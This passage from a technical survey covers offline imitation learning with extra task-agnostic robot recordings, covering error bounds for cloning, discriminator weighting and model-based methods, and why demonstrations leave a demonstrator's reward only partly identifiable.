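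The main choice left to the user is the cost. Earlier DICE work with the Wasserstein distance used a different form of it that in practice restricts the cost to straight-line distance between states. This can mislead, since a gripper just outside the microwave door and one just inside it are close in space but many steps apart. Yan and colleagues learn the cost from the recordings by training a network to place states near each other if one follows the other in the data and far apart otherwise. Distance then reflects how easily the robot gets from one state to the other. They also use SMODICE's pseudo-reward to lower the cost of states typical of the expert. (Their main text prints the pseudo-reward with a plus sign, which would raise the cost of such states, but the proof in their appendix has the required minus sign.) They mix a little of $d^E$ into the denominator of the pseudo-reward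 to keep it finite where the task-agnostic data have no coverage. In their ablations on simulated robots, costs built from only the learned distance or only the pseudo-reward failed.

SMODICE is a special case in which the cost is $-R(s_i)$, which depends only on the learner's state. The total cost is then the negative of the learner's average pseudo-reward, whatever the plan. With $\epsilon_2 = 1$ and as $\epsilon_1$ approaches zero, the objective becomes SMODICE's, including the pull towards the behaviour policy.

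The pull toward the dataset behaves differently with other transport costs. If moving a unit of probability between any two different states has a cost of 1, and we ignore $\epsilon_1$, the Wasserstein distance in the one-time choice between $a$ and $b$ is $\gamma\,|p-0.9|$. This distance rises at a constant rate on either side of the expert's 90%, so a slight pull has no effect, whereas with KL, which is flat at its minimum, even a slight pull shifts the answer. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner picks $a$ exactly 90% of the time for any $\epsilon_2$ up to about 0.20. Above that, its choice shifts quickly toward the dataset's, and at $\epsilon_2 = 0.5$ it picks $a$ only 40% of the time.

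## What has been proved about when extra data helps

The worked examples so far used exact occupancies, as if the laboratory had unlimited data. With finite data, every method loses some performance. Several theorems bound this loss, measured by the *imitation gap*, which is the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

Most of the theorems use a simple model with $|S|$ states, episodes of exactly $H$ steps, and an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No policy can score above $H$, so a bound larger than $H$ is useless. The figures below are for a problem with 50 states, 4 actions and 100 steps. They leave out constant factors, so only their orders of magnitude matter.

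### Expert demonstrations alone

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, work out the best that any learner can do with $N$ demonstrations and nothing else. If the expert is deterministic, the gap for behavioural cloning is at most of order

$$\min\left\{H,\ \frac{|S|H^2}{N}\right\}.$$

Suppose the expert has probability $p$ of being in a certain state at a certain step. All $N$ demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability $(1-p)^N$, and $p(1-p)^N$ is never more than $1/N$. Summing over the states, the expert has at most a $|S|/N$ chance of being in a state that none of the demonstrations reached at that step. Over $H$ steps the chance is at most $|S|H/N$, and each such encounter can reduce the total reward by up to $H$.

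On a task where the worst possible gap is 100, $|S|H^2/N$ is 50,000 with 10 demonstrations. It drops below 100 only after 5,000 demonstrations and reaches 10 at 50,000.

In the worst case, no other method does better. The proof uses an example with one bad state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, a single good action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a random good state. As *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains, in a state that no demonstration visited, an offline learner doesn't know what the expert would have done or what any action does. It has to guess, and a wrong guess can lose all reward for the rest of the episode. Rajaraman and colleagues show that querying the expert over $N$ episodes doesn't improve the worst case either.

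Task-agnostic recordings can supply some of what is missing, because they at least show what actions do. Rajaraman and colleagues also bound how much this could help, by giving the learner exact knowledge of the dynamics. For a deterministic expert, the gap is then at most of order $\min\{H\sqrt{|S|/N},\ |S|H^{3/2}/N\}$, and no learner can guarantee better than order $|S|H/N$. In the running problem, a gap of 10 would take somewhere between 500 and 5,000 demonstrations, compared with 50,000 without the dynamics. That is a large reduction, but still far more demonstrations than a laboratory with only one has. Recordings can do better than this in the worst case only if they also contain some of the expert's own choices. For experts who randomise, the paper's best upper bound with known dynamics is no better than the one for cloning.

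The algorithm behind the improved bound copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover, and matches visit frequencies only in the remaining states. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary occupancy matching can't achieve the same rate, because it may choose a different action even where the expert's action is known. If they are right, DemoDICE would share this weakness, because it uses the expert's actions only as part of a distribution to match.

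The demonstration counts are so high partly because this model has a separate policy for each time step. Seeing the expert pull the handle at step 3 doesn't help the learner decide what to do at the handle at step 4, so there are 5,000 combinations of state and step to learn. A policy shared across steps avoids this repetition, and Foster and colleagues prove linear growth for that case. Their bound is of order $H\log|\Pi|/N$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. With 4 actions in each of 50 states, there are $4^{50}$ deterministic policies, whose logarithm is about 69, so about 700 demonstrations bring the bound down to 10. For experts who randomise, however, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even with a shared policy.

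### Cloning everything together

The obvious way to use the extra recordings is to pool them with the demonstrations and clone the lot. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, analyse this for a deterministic expert. They suppose that each of $N$ trajectories comes from the expert with probability $\eta$ and from the behaviour policy otherwise. Writing $J_E$ and $J_\beta$ for the expected returns of the expert and the behaviour policy, they bound the gap by a quantity of order

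$$(1-\eta)(J_E - J_\beta) + \frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}.$$

The pooled data look exactly as if one policy had produced them all, a blend whose return is $\eta J_E + (1-\eta)J_\beta$. Cloning recovers this blend, so its shortfall from the expert has two parts. One is the difference between the expert and the blend, which more data of the same composition doesn't reduce. The other is the usual error from cloning with finite data, which shrinks as $N$ grows.

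Suppose the expert scores 90, the behaviour policy scores 30 and $\eta = 0.1$. The first term is then $0.9 \times 60 = 54$. With a million trajectories the second term is about 7, so the bound on the gap is about 61. The bound for cloning only the 100,000 expert trajectories is 5. If the laboratory has 10 demonstrations and keeps adding recordings, $\eta$ falls and the blend gets worse. The first term is 54 with 90 recordings and 59.4 with 990.

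Pooling can still help if the behaviour policy is nearly as good as the expert, because the first term is then small and the learner benefits from the larger $N$. With only 10 demonstrations, both bounds exceed 100 and don't determine which approach is better. This fits the mixed results Żołna and colleagues got on their block tasks.

Li and colleagues also prove that the first term is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, every state is absorbing, so the learner stays where it starts whatever it does. One action pays 1 per step and the other pays 0. The expert always takes the first and the behaviour policy always takes the second. The cloned policy takes the paying action a tenth of the time when $\eta = 0.1$, and scores 10 where the expert scores 100. (Always taking the most common action in the pool would be worse, and score 0.)

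This example also shows that equal state occupancy doesn't guarantee equal return when the reward depends on the action. The cloned policy visits every state exactly as often as the expert does, because its actions can't change its state. A method that uses only the expert's states would therefore find nothing to correct, even though the policy earns a tenth of the expert's return.

An earlier version of the paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023), gives two further results on when pooling is safe. Extra data from the expert's own policy help, since they are more demonstrations. Extra data that never include a state the expert visits do no harm. In a small problem, cloning fills in a table with one row per state, so recordings of an arm sorting cups on the far side of the room only fill in rows that the microwave task never uses. The harmful recordings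 are those that pass through the expert's states but show a different action there, such as pushing at the microwave handle. A neural network doesn't learn each state separately, so in practice the cup recordings may also interfere with learning the microwave task.

The table picture also undervalues some recordings. If the arm starts with its hand beside the microwave, where the expert never was, and moves it to the handle, the recording shows how to return to a state the expert visited. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) therefore selects recorded actions by the states they lead to, whether or not they resemble anything the expert did. Its error bound for an optimal, deterministic expert multiplies the error from states that neither the demonstrations nor the selected data cover by the episode length. The term for states from which a recorded action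 leads to a demonstrated state has no such factor.

### Weighting the recordings with a discriminator

To remove the persistent term, Li and colleagues weight the pooled data before cloning. Their method, called WBCU in the earlier version and ISW-BC in the later one, trains a discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the pool. It uses the discriminator to estimate $d^E(s,a)/d^U(s,a)$ and takes this ratio directly as the weight $w(s,a)$ of each recorded pair, whereas DemoDICE uses the ratio's logarithm as a pseudo-reward. It discards pairs with weights below a threshold. Unlike the DICE methods, ISW-BC has no value function and no penalty for departing from the dataset. In the previous section's example, where the expert picks $a$ 90% of the time and the dataset 10%, each recorded $a$ gets weight 9 and each $b$ gets $1/9$. In 100 recorded pairs, the ten $a$'s then have a total weight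 of 90 and the ninety $b$'s a total of 10, so the learner picks $a$ exactly 90% of the time. Li and colleagues note more generally that DemoDICE's regularised weights may fail to recover the expert even with infinite data.

Li and colleagues prove that, with finite data, ISW-BC gives exactly the same policy as cloning the demonstrations alone if the discriminator treats every state-action pair separately and the threshold is zero. The best such discriminator gives each pair the weight $w = \hat d^E/\hat d^U$, where $\hat d^E$ and $\hat d^U$ are the pair's observed frequencies in the demonstrations and in the pool. Weighted cloning multiplies this weight by $\hat d^U$, which leaves $\hat d^E$, so the pool has no effect on the policy. A correct pull that appears only in the old recordings has $\hat d^E = 0$ and so gets no weight.

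The discriminator can therefore help only if it generalises, giving a high score to a pair absent from the demonstrations because it resembles one of the demonstrated pairs. If the operator pulled the handle at a height of 30 cm, the discriminator should score a pull at 31 cm in the unlabelled data as expert and a push at 31 cm as non-expert. But training labels both as negative, because the labels mark which dataset a pair came from. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can learn only to tell the datasets apart, perhaps by the lighting on the day of the demonstration.

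Li and colleagues work out a condition under which this doesn't happen. Their discriminator computes a score $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle$ from a fixed list of features $\phi$, with fewer features than there are pairs. They assume that some ideal $\bar\theta$ gives positive scores to all expert-like pairs, in either dataset, and negative scores to all other pairs. Training finds a different vector, $\theta^*$, which minimises the loss $L$ on the misleading labels. Good generalisation requires

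$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(L(\bar\theta)-L(\theta^*)\big)}{\tau}} < \frac{\Delta}{K}.$$

The left side limits how far $\theta^*$ can be from $\bar\theta$, where $\tau$ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. On the right, $\Delta$ is the margin between the lowest expert-like score and the highest other score under $\bar\theta$, and $K$ measures how quickly that margin can shrink as $\theta$ moves. If the inequality holds, the trained discriminator still ranks every expert-like pair above every other pair, so some threshold separates them. The features have to make expert-like recordings look so much like demonstrations that training gains little by telling them apart.

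If all this holds, the gap is of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N_E + N_S/\mu},$$

where $N_E$ is the number of demonstrations, $N_S$ is the number of other recordings and $\mu$ is the largest ratio between how often the expert and the behaviour policy produce one of the expert's state-action pairs. With $\mu = 2$, each recording is worth half a demonstration, so 100,000 recordings bring the bound down to 10 even if there are only a handful of demonstrations.

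This is the strongest of these results for a laboratory with few demonstrations, but it relies heavily on its assumptions. Li and colleagues say that they have no method for finding suitable features and that the theorem needs a threshold nobody would know in advance. In their experiments, they set the threshold to zero and found that neural networks usually learn adequate features. When Li and colleagues corrupted some of the recorded actions, ISW-BC beat both kinds of plain cloning on average. They also tested image classification, which is imitation with $H = 1$ and so has no compounding error. Average accuracy over six image styles was 84.1% from the target style alone, 83.6% from all styles pooled and 85.2% with weighting. This order matches the theory, but the differences are small.

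### Using the recordings to learn the dynamics

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses the recordings to learn how the environment responds, rather than to find expert behaviour as ISW-BC does. Its method, MILO, fits a dynamics model to the recordings, then searches for a policy whose state-action occupancy in the model matches the expert's. MILO penalises state-action pairs where the model is uncertain, so the policy can't exploit the model's mistakes.

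The bound on the gap has one term for each dataset:

$$8H^2\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^E}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big] \;+\; 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|F|/\delta)}{2n_E}}.$$

Here $\sigma(s,a)$ bounds the model's error at a state-action pair, $n_E$ is the number of expert steps, $F$ is a set of candidate cost functions that must include the true one, and the bound fails with probability at most $2\delta$. The first average is over the expert's pairs, so the model only has to be accurate where the expert goes. With enough recordings of those pairs, the first term vanishes and the remaining error grows only in proportion to $H$. The recorded behaviour can be far worse than the expert's, because the method doesn't copy it and only uses it to learn what the expert's actions would do.

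For small problems, Chang and colleagues bound the first term by roughly $H^2\sqrt{C|S|^2|A|/n_O}$, where $n_O$ is the number of recorded steps, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $C$ is the largest ratio of the expert's occupancy to the recordings'. In the running problem with $C = 2$, reducing this bound to 10 takes about 20 billion recorded steps. Their experiments used a million steps on simulated robots with far more states, and the method came close to the expert on three of the five robots. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for deciding how much data to collect.

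| Result | Extra information available | Demonstrations needed for a bound of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate policy at each step (Rajaraman and colleagues) | None | 50,000 |
| Cloning, one policy for all steps (Foster and colleagues) | None | About 700 |
| Copying plus matching (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Exact dynamics | 5,000 |
| Cloning the pool (Li and colleagues) | Recordings from a policy that scores 60 less | More than five-sixths of all the data |
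| ISW-BC (Li and colleagues) | 100,000 recordings with $\mu = 2$, and suitable features | A handful |
| MILO (Chang and colleagues) | 20 billion recorded steps with $C = 2$ | About 200, if every step were an independent sample |

(The MILO row brings each of the two terms down to 10. Like the bound of Foster and colleagues, it assumes that one policy serves for all steps.)

SMODICE has a guarantee of its own, in an appendix to the paper by Ma and colleagues, but it covers less than one might hope. It applies to the $\chi^2$ version in small problems, and bounds the error in $V$, the function from which SMODICE computes its weights:

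$$\|V^*-\hat V\|_\infty \le \frac{2(2+R_{\max})(2+\gamma)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^4 D_{\min}^2}\sqrt{\frac{2|S|}{n}\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest pseudo-reward, $D_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the dataset that any state-action pair takes up, and $n$ is the number of observations. For $\gamma = 0.99$, data spread evenly over the 200 pairs and a largest pseudo-reward of 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 in $V$ with 95% confidence takes about $10^{31}$ observations. The result shows little more than that the error shrinks with more data. It does not show that an accurate $V$ leads to a good return. It also assumes that the expert's occupancy is known exactly, so it leaves out the error from having few demonstrations, although a shortage of demonstrations is the reason for using the method. One step of the proof also requires the estimated dynamics to satisfy a condition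 that the theorem states only for the true dynamics.

### What coverage means in each proof

Each of these theorems requires some form of coverage, but the forms differ a lot. SMODICE's derivation requires the recordings to include every *state* the expert visits. Ma and colleagues call this necessary for imitation to succeed, though they add in a footnote that it isn't needed in practice and serves to avoid division by zero. It isn't sufficient, since the recordings may include reaching the handle but never pulling it. The finite-sample guarantee has a much stronger requirement, that the recordings include every possible *state-action pair*, even those that involve dropping a kettle.

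MILO and ISW-BC both require only the state-action pairs the expert produces. MILO needs them to predict the consequences of the expert's actions, while ISW-BC needs them as extra examples to copy. In the absorbing-state example, the behaviour policy never takes the rewarded action, so $\mu$ is infinite. The recordings are therefore useless as demonstrations, and weighting can do no better than discard them.

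The ratio $\mu$ compares the two policies *at the same time step*, which rules out some of the data that motivated the approach. In the recording where the arm starts at the handle and pulls the door open, the pull happens at step 0, but the expert pulls at step 1. Under the theorem, that recording doesn't cover the expert's pull, and stitching it to another recording of the reach gains nothing. A policy shared across steps would presumably avoid this, but Foster and colleagues' result for shared policies applies only to expert data.

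Ratios of this kind also become infinite if a single pair is missing from the data, however rarely the expert uses that pair. In the first form of MILO's bound, a missing pair instead adds an amount proportional to the time the expert spends there. The multiplier is 80,000 when $H = 100$, so a missing pair that takes up a thousandth of the expert's time still adds 80 to the bound.

When commands are continuous, no recording will repeat the expert's forces exactly, so the recordings cannot be expected to cover the expert's pairs. Chang and colleagues replace the ratio with a condition on features. Suppose the next state depends linearly on the force applied, the recordings contain pulls of 2 and 6 newtons, and the expert pulls with 4. No recording matches the expert's pair, but the two recorded forces are enough to work out what 4 newtons would do. Formally, the recordings have to vary in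 every direction of feature space in which the expert's data vary. This requires an assumption about how the world works. If the door has a catch that gives way at exactly 4 newtons, a linear model will miss it.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by training MILO on recordings from progressively worse behaviour policies. On a simulated four-legged robot, MILO's score went from 1.02 times the expert's to 0.99, and then to 0.21 when the recordings came from random behaviour. On a simulated two-legged runner, it fell from 0.96 to 0.01 at the first reduction in the behaviour policy's quality. The behaviour policy's score is only a rough proxy for coverage, but the results are consistent with performance staying high until the recordings lose something essential.

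### The expert as the standard

All of these bounds on return compare the learner with the expert under the true reward. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Foster and colleagues require the expert to be optimal. Li and colleagues describe their expert as good, and the selection method based on resulting states assumes an optimal expert.

The advice about extra data can reverse when the expert is poor. Suppose the operator scores 40, while the old recordings come from a controller that scores 70. The term $(1-\eta)(J_E-J_\beta)$ is then negative. With $\eta = 0.1$, cloning the whole pool approaches a score of 67, which is 27 better than the operator. If ISW-BC worked perfectly, it would filter out the better controller's actions and return to 40, since its data contain no sign that the operator was the one making mistakes.

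The cloning bounds hold for every reward between 0 and 1 at once, and MILO's bound holds for every cost function in $F$, so neither requires knowing which one is the true one. But these rewards and costs depend only on the recorded state and action. If the robot doesn't record wear on the hinge, a policy with a gap of zero may still wreck a hinge that the operator was protecting by being gentle.

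## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a goal

A learner can meet the bounds in the previous section without recovering the operator's intended reward. That goal matters when the environment changes, for example when the microwave moves to another shelf or its door becomes stiff. Even unlimited demonstrations, with every state and action recorded perfectly, would leave much of the goal undetermined.

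*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Given a policy and an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions, the task is to find the rewards that would produce that policy. A reward is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely.

### Many rewards explain one demonstration

In the microwave chain, suppose the arm can reach or wait at *away*, and can pull, hold on or slip back at *handle*. The expert reaches at once and pulls at once. Let each state have its own reward per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Comparing the expert's return with the return from each other action shows that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

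$$r_{\text{handle}} \le r_{\text{open}} \quad\text{and}\quad r_{\text{away}} \le 0.1\,r_{\text{handle}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{open}}.$$

The obvious reward, which is 1 for an open door and 0 otherwise, satisfies both conditions. So does a reward of 0.8 at *away*, 0 at *handle* and 1 at *open*, which would suit an operator who likes having the arm out of the way almost as much as having the door open. A reward of 5 everywhere also satisfies them, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

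These rewards call for the same behaviour with the present door but different behaviour with a stiff one. Suppose each pull opens the door only 30% of the time. Under the obvious reward, the arm should still reach for the handle and keep pulling. Under the 0.8 reward, waiting at *away* for ever yields 8, while going to the handle and pulling until the door opens yields about 7.4, so the arm should leave the microwave alone. No number of demonstrations with the original door would show which behaviour the operator wanted.

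The field has faced this problem from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recount how Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which state rewards are compatible with a deterministic optimal policy. Among these, Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward, but the selection depends on the rule as well as on the expert's behaviour.

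Some of the rewards that fit look nothing like the original. *Potential-based shaping* takes any function $\Phi$ of the state and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy does not change. For example, if we start with the obvious reward and set $\Phi$ to 10 at *handle* and 0 elsewhere, reaching for the handle earns 9, holding on earns $-1$ per step, and pulling earns $-10$. Anyone who read these rewards as preferences would conclude that the operator likes touching the handle and dislikes opening the door. Yet the expert's return is still $9 - 0.9 \times 10 + 8.1 = 8.1$.

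Demonstrations constrain the reward even less in states the expert never visits. An operator who never drops the kettle behaves the same way whether the penalty for dropping it is 1 or 1,000. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an optimal expert's demonstrations leave the reward in such states almost unconstrained. It could even be large and positive, as long as the steps leading there carry a large enough penalty to keep the expert away. The size of the penalty matters a lot for a clumsier robot, because it affects how far the robot should keep from the kettle.

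### Noisy experts and changed environments

An expert who never errs reveals which actions are best but not by how much. Researchers therefore often assume that the expert errs more often when errors matter less. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta A(s,a))$, where $A$ is the action's advantage under the true reward and $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. If an operator pulls nine times as often as they push, the advantage of pulling exceeds that of pushing by $(\ln 9)/\beta$.

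Cao and colleagues study a similar model, in which the expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness of its own choices. They prove that the rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a reward under which $\pi$ is optimal and $v(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The terms in $v$ have the same form as shaping. With 50 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 200 numbers. The policy fixes 150 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and leaves one free number per state. What the policy doesn't reveal is how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

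The choice among rewards that fit the demonstrations does no harm if the robot works in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under either noisy model, all rewards that fit rank policies in the same order in that environment. If the expert is optimal instead, the rewards that fit can rank suboptimal policies differently, but they have the same optimal policies when the data show every optimal action in every state.

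A change in the environment removes these guarantees. The hard yank in the earlier example opens the door half the time and jams it otherwise. A reward of 2 for opening and −2 for jamming averages zero, as does a reward of 0 for both outcomes, so behaviour with this door can't distinguish the two rewards. If someone repairs the door so that a yank always works, the first reward gives 2 for a yank and the second still gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any average value, some reward that fits the old behaviour assigns that value to the action. This result describes the worst of the rewards that fit, and it requires that rewards can depend on the next state. An algorithm may choose a better reward, but the demonstrations don't guarantee it.

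Changing the discount factor also causes trouble, because the shaping terms cancel only for the $\gamma$ used to construct them. If a robot plans with the shaped microwave reward but uses a discount factor below about 0.82 instead of 0.9, its best policy is to take hold of the handle and never pull. If $\Phi(\text{handle})$ is 1,000 rather than 10, a discount factor of 0.899 is enough to have this effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can be unsafe, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. People's discount factors aren't known, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which people's discounting isn't exponential.

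Changing the environment can also reveal more about the reward, provided that the *expert* acts in both versions. An operator who walks away from the stiff door and one who keeps pulling have different rewards, even if they treated the old door alike. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different dynamics or discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant. The two situations must differ enough that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, leaves both policies the same. If the situations are nearly identical, small errors in estimating the policies cause large errors in the estimated reward. The theorem also assumes that the expert follows the noisy model. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that, without that model, a well-chosen set of environments identifies a state-based reward up to its scale and an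 added constant.

A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. With one step left, the expert weighs only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state, but with two steps left, it also weighs the next reward. Comparing the expert's choices at different times therefore helps separate present rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant in a deterministic environment where the arm can wait at the start and can reach every state within $d$ steps. For the microwave chain, that deadline is three steps. The result again assumes the noisy model, and it requires exact knowledge of the expert's policy at each step.

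The task-agnostic recordings don't provide a second environment in this sense. They may show how a stiff door responds, but not how the operator of interest would handle it. Even unlimited recordings can only give the learner complete knowledge of the dynamics, which all of these theorems already assume it has.

Transport planners face the same problem when they use records of past trips to predict the effect of a toll. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review such models in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and point out that, with the right units, a traveller's occupancy times the number of travellers gives the expected traffic on each road. A model that matches occupancies can therefore reproduce present demand without necessarily recovering preferences that would still hold after the toll.

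Different goals can fit the same choices but predict very different behaviour when conditions change. In an invented example, a toll road saves ten minutes and costs \$2, and 70% of drivers take it. In a standard choice model, the log-odds of taking the road are 10 times the weight of a minute minus 2 times the weight of a dollar, and 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Weights of 0.1 per minute and 0.076 per dollar fit this figure, and so do weights of 0.3 and 1.08. If the toll doubles to \$4, the first pair predicts that 67% of drivers will take the road, and the second predicts 21%.

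Tran and colleagues add that the cause of a person's behaviour may not be a preference. Someone who appears to avoid a toll road may be sensitive to price, but they may also have to drop a child at school by a deadline, lack a car or not know about the road. The GPS record may also have a gap. An apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare. A flexible reward model can treat any of these factors as part of the reward and still fit the trips.

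### Why the pseudo-reward is not a goal

SMODICE and related methods assign each state a pseudo-reward, the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visits to the dataset's. This is not the expert's reward, because it changes whenever the dataset does. Suppose the expert spends 40% of its discounted time at a target state. With the expert and its goal unchanged, the target scores $\log 8 = 2.08$ if it accounts for 5% of the dataset's discounted visits and $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ if it accounts for 80%.

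The KL penalty on states cancels this dependence in the matching objective, but the dependence remains if somebody optimises the score alone. Suppose the laboratory's recordings show the arm at *away* 5% of the time, at *handle* 5% and at *open* 90%, because most of them show it idling beside an open microwave. The pseudo-rewards are then 0.69, 0.59 and −0.11. The best policy under these scores is to wait at *away* for ever, for a return of 6.9, while the expert, who opens the door, gets 0.37. These scores also break the condition $r_{\text{handle}} \le r_{\text{open}}$, so they aren't among the rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. The scores from the earlier recordings meet both conditions, but only because those recordings showed an open door 10% of the time.

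The pseudo-reward does provide a weaker guarantee, that the expert's average score is at least as high as that of the recorded behaviour. Averaged over the expert's visits, the pseudo-reward equals $\mathrm{KL}(d^E\|d^O)$, which is never negative. Averaged over the dataset's visits, it equals $-\mathrm{KL}(d^O\|d^E)$, which is never positive. Some other policy may still score far above the expert. The same caution applies to reusing the trained discriminator's scores as a reward for another robot or another kitchen.

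### Separating goals from mistakes

The results on identifying a reward assumed that the expert was optimal or erred in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

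For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, namely the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The proof is that short, and it already gives the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. Suppose an operator always fumbles twice at the microwave handle before pulling. All of these accounts fit:

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing actions | What a robot with that goal should do |
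|---|---|---|
| An open door | Sensible but clumsy | Open the door without fumbling |
| Exactly these movements | Flawless | Fumble twice, then open the door |
| Nothing | Fixed habit | Anything |
| A shut door | Clumsy, and backwards | Keep the door shut |

Occupancy matching in effect adopts the account in which the operator wanted exactly these movements.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of the operator's behaviour doesn't help to identify the goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Accounts that treat the operator as flawless or purely habitual need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are close to the shortest possible. They argue that a realistic account of human bias needs far more detail.

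The claim about realistic accounts is the weaker part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. A realistic account may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, much as the laws of physics and a starting state may be the shortest way to generate a long list of events. The account with the reversed goal is harder to dismiss because it negates both the planner and the reward in the sensible account, which changes the length of the program very little. A preference for short programs therefore gives little reason to choose between an operator who wants the door open and one who wants it shut.

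Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how few assumptions are enough. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that attributes the delay to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

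Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone doesn't rule out the reversed goal, since the person might be minimising the opposite reward in every task. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents planned in small navigation problems, then used it to infer the reward. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person often did better.

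How wrong the model of the demonstrator can be depends on what the learner needs from the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational model still leads to the right optimal policies if the demonstrator, in every state, takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The model ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational, though the model's $\beta$ may be wrong. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error.

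The pause at the drawer handle that Lazzati and colleagues found in human demonstrations shows how easily a person can fail even the mildest of these conditions. Suppose the operator waits four steps at the handle and then pulls, and the recorded state hardly changes during the pause. Waiting then makes up 80% of the actions in that state. Inference with a Boltzmann-rational model would therefore favour a reward that makes waiting better than pulling.

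Mistakes can also make a goal easier to identify, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes to expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which it prefers. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

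Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, show that less skilled demonstrators can help narrow down what an expert's goal might be. Their learner sees one optimal expert and several others, and knows the most by which each of the others' returns can fall short of the expert's. Suppose the expert always pulls the microwave door gently and a trainee always pulls firmly. The expert alone shows that a gentle pull is at least as good as a firm one. If the trainee's return is known to be at most 0.1 lower, a gentle pull is at most 0.1 better, so the operator can't care very much about the hinge.

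The extra demonstrators help most if they act differently from the expert but do nearly as well. A trainee who copies the expert adds nothing, and neither does one whose known limit is so loose that every reward satisfies it. Estimating the narrower set of rewards also takes more data, especially if the weaker demonstrators rarely choose some of their actions. The task-agnostic dataset is full of weaker behaviour but doesn't include the limits, and without them a firm pull in an old recording doesn't show how bad a firm pull is.

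### Responding to the wrong cue

Even when the goal is only to copy actions, demonstrations may not show what the expert was responding to. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The person looks at the cup, but the robot may learn to use the bowl to find the cup, and it will still grasp the cup in every training example. If somebody moves the bowl, the robot reaches for the wrong place.

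This is usually called *causal confusion*, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019). The learner sees everything the expert saw but doesn't know which parts of it caused the expert's actions. The right demonstrations would resolve causal confusion, but not the ambiguity of rewards. If the expert also demonstrated the task with the bowl in many other places, the data would show that the hand follows the cup. More demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup would not help.

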